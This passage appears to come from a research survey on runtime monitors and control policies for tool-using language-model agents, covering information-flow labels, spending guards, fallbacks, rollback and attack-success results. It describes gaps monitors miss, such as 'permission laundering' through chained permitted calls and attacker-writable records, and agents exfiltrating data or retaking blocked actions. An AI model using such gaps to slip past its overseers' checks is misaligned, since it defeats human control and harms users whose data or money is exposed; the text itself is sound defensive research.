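The evaluation used two collections of recorded coding tasks, one with 199 attacks and 218 harmless runs and the other with 145 attacks and 1,372 harmless runs. The results exclude runs involving databases or background programs that the system does not trace, and attacks that broke no rule about the flow of information. In the remaining runs, the system blocked every attack, but it also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in the first collection and 5.0% in the second.

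### Harm from permitted steps

The PocketFlow policy checks each file read and tool call separately, so it misses many harms. *Mind the GAP*, a 2026 study of tool-call safety, gives the example of an agent that looks up a patient list and a medication database. Each query is permitted, but the combined results reveal who takes which drug. *ChainCaps* (2026) calls a related failure "permission laundering", in which restricted data pass through a series of permitted calls to somewhere they should not be.

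Payments are a simpler case. A limit of £100 per transfer does not prevent ten transfers of £100. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a rule with a running total. If $\mathit{spent}_{k,w}$ is the amount already sent to recipient $k$ on day $w$, the monitor permits a further transfer of $v$ only when

$$\mathit{spent}_{k,w}+v\le c.$$

With $c=100$, the monitor permits a transfer of £60, then refuses one of £50 but would permit one of £40. The invariant $\mathit{spent}_{k,w}\le c$ holds at the start of each day, and the guard preserves it. Moon and Varshney's theorem can accommodate such a rule, because their policy may refer to the state as well as the action. Someone still has to choose the right total to limit, since this rule would allow £100 to each of fifty recipients.

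A monitor can track information by keeping a label on each file, which serves the same purpose as a running total. In the main example from Sistla and colleagues, a company's inventory is labelled "sensitive" and a status report "public". The agent uploads the report to an outside website, then overwrites the report with the inventory. The policy permits both actions, but the second changes the report's label to "sensitive". When the agent repeats the same upload command, the monitor refuses it.

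The monitor labels data conservatively. If a script reads one file and writes another, the monitor gives the second file the first one's label even if the script copied nothing, so it can raise false alarms. The agent's working memory also has a label, which becomes at least as restrictive as the label of anything the agent reads.

A single scale of labels would still miss the patient example. If both databases are labelled "internal", their combination is also "internal", even though it reveals more than either alone. The designer could instead use two labels, one for patient identities and one for medication, and forbid any output that carries both. Tether's policy language allows this, but the designer has to anticipate the dangerous combination.

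Other researchers write such rules in temporal logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version that can refer to data and times, and finds that more precise rules depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write to. The monitor's information about events can therefore be wrong for software too, even though the values at the boundary are exact.

Honesty is harder to specify than any of these. Suppose an agent emails a customer, "Your refund has been sent." The framework represents this as an email with a recipient and some text. The email is truthful if the refund went out. If it did not, the email is false, but it is an honest mistake if the agent had good reason to believe the refund had been sent. A policy on typed actions cannot distinguish these cases, because they depend on what the sentence means, what happened and what the agent had reason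 to believe. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee.

A designer can still protect a few important claims. The framework could offer a "confirm refund" message and permit it only when its records contain a completed refund. But if the agent can also write free text, it can make the same claim there, and a message can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true. Checking free text requires a judge that can interpret language. Ray notes that even the rule "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" needs such a judge, and a theorem that assumes a perfect judge does not apply to a fallible one.

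### What takes over when an agent has to stop

PocketFlow turns a refused action into a step with no effect instead of switching to another controller, and the language model can try something else until it reaches the step limit. Ray shows that if the effects so far have obeyed a safety property, refusing the next action cannot violate it, because refusing adds no effect. Refusing is always safe in this sense, so "do nothing" is a fallback controller that needs no design.

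However, a rule about effects may let an agent stop in a very bad state. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a new insurer. It cancels the old insurance, and the monitor then refuses the payment for the new one because it would exceed a spending limit. The customer now has no insurance, even though every step obeyed the policy. Requiring that a purchase eventually follow each cancellation is a liveness property. Ray proves that no monitor of this kind can enforce a similar rule, that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The monitor cannot take back a payment, and refusing all payments would block tasks that were going to be completed properly.

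The Simplex approach suggests a better specification, in which the monitor permits the cancellation only if an acceptable outcome can still be reached afterwards without the language model's help. The simplest way to ensure this here is an invariant that the customer always has at least one active insurance contract. The guard on cancelling then requires another contract to be active, so the agent has to buy the new insurance first. If the monitor refuses the purchase, the customer keeps the old contract.

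Where no such ordering exists, the fallback has to make a repair, such as restoring an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always cut back an agent's context but can only partly restore the outside world. Tether can discard a command's effects because it has not yet released them. Once a payment has gone out, restoring the agent's earlier memory may lead it to pay again, because it no longer has a record of the payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that restoring a checkpoint can repeat external actions in this way unless the system records which effects it has released.

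According to the same study, repeating an action is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not happen, or if a repeat has no further effect. A payment that times out presents the same problem as the aircraft's lost confirmation. The monitor should count the money as spent until the bank reports otherwise, and each request should carry a number so that the bank can ignore duplicates.

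Another option is compensation, in which the system takes a new action to make up for an old one, such as refunding a payment. The idea comes from 1980s database research. *POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. As in fail-safe correctness, the result is an acceptable state rather than the original one. A refund may arrive late or fail, and the system cannot unsend an email. SagaLLM also relies on a language model to write the compensating actions, so they are as unproved as the agent.

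The designer has to reserve enough steps for cleaning up. If PocketFlow's limit is 20 steps and cleaning up after a task takes three, the agent must stop new work after step 17. This is the braking-distance condition with steps in place of metres. The policy must also permit the clean-up actions, or the monitor will block its own fallback.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some way of undoing changes in only 27 of 435 works. Ways of undoing external effects, such as payments, were rarer still.

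More often, the system returns control to the language model. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
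| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

When the monitor asked for a new plan without blocking the action, the language model could still take that action, and sometimes did. Blocking the action and asking for a new plan worked best, because the block kept the system safe and the explanation helped the agent finish the task. This combination uses the language model as its own fallback for completing the task, which is acceptable only where stopping is already safe.

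In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, and a verifier checks it against the specification before the agent calls any tool. If the monitor later blocks an action, the plan guides the agent back to a permitted course, much as the stored plan did in Mehmood and colleagues' version of Simplex. Across several benchmarks, the system completed an average of 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives and broke no rules.

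Blocking an action can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tasks in which a forbidden action would have silently corrupted the data and made success impossible, so blocking it at the boundary raised the completion rate.

A person can also serve as the fallback, as in AgentSpec's rule about bank transfers. Unlike a car moving at 12 metres per second, a stopped agent can usually wait for an answer. But a seat reservation may expire before anyone replies, so the designer still has to specify what happens if no answer comes.
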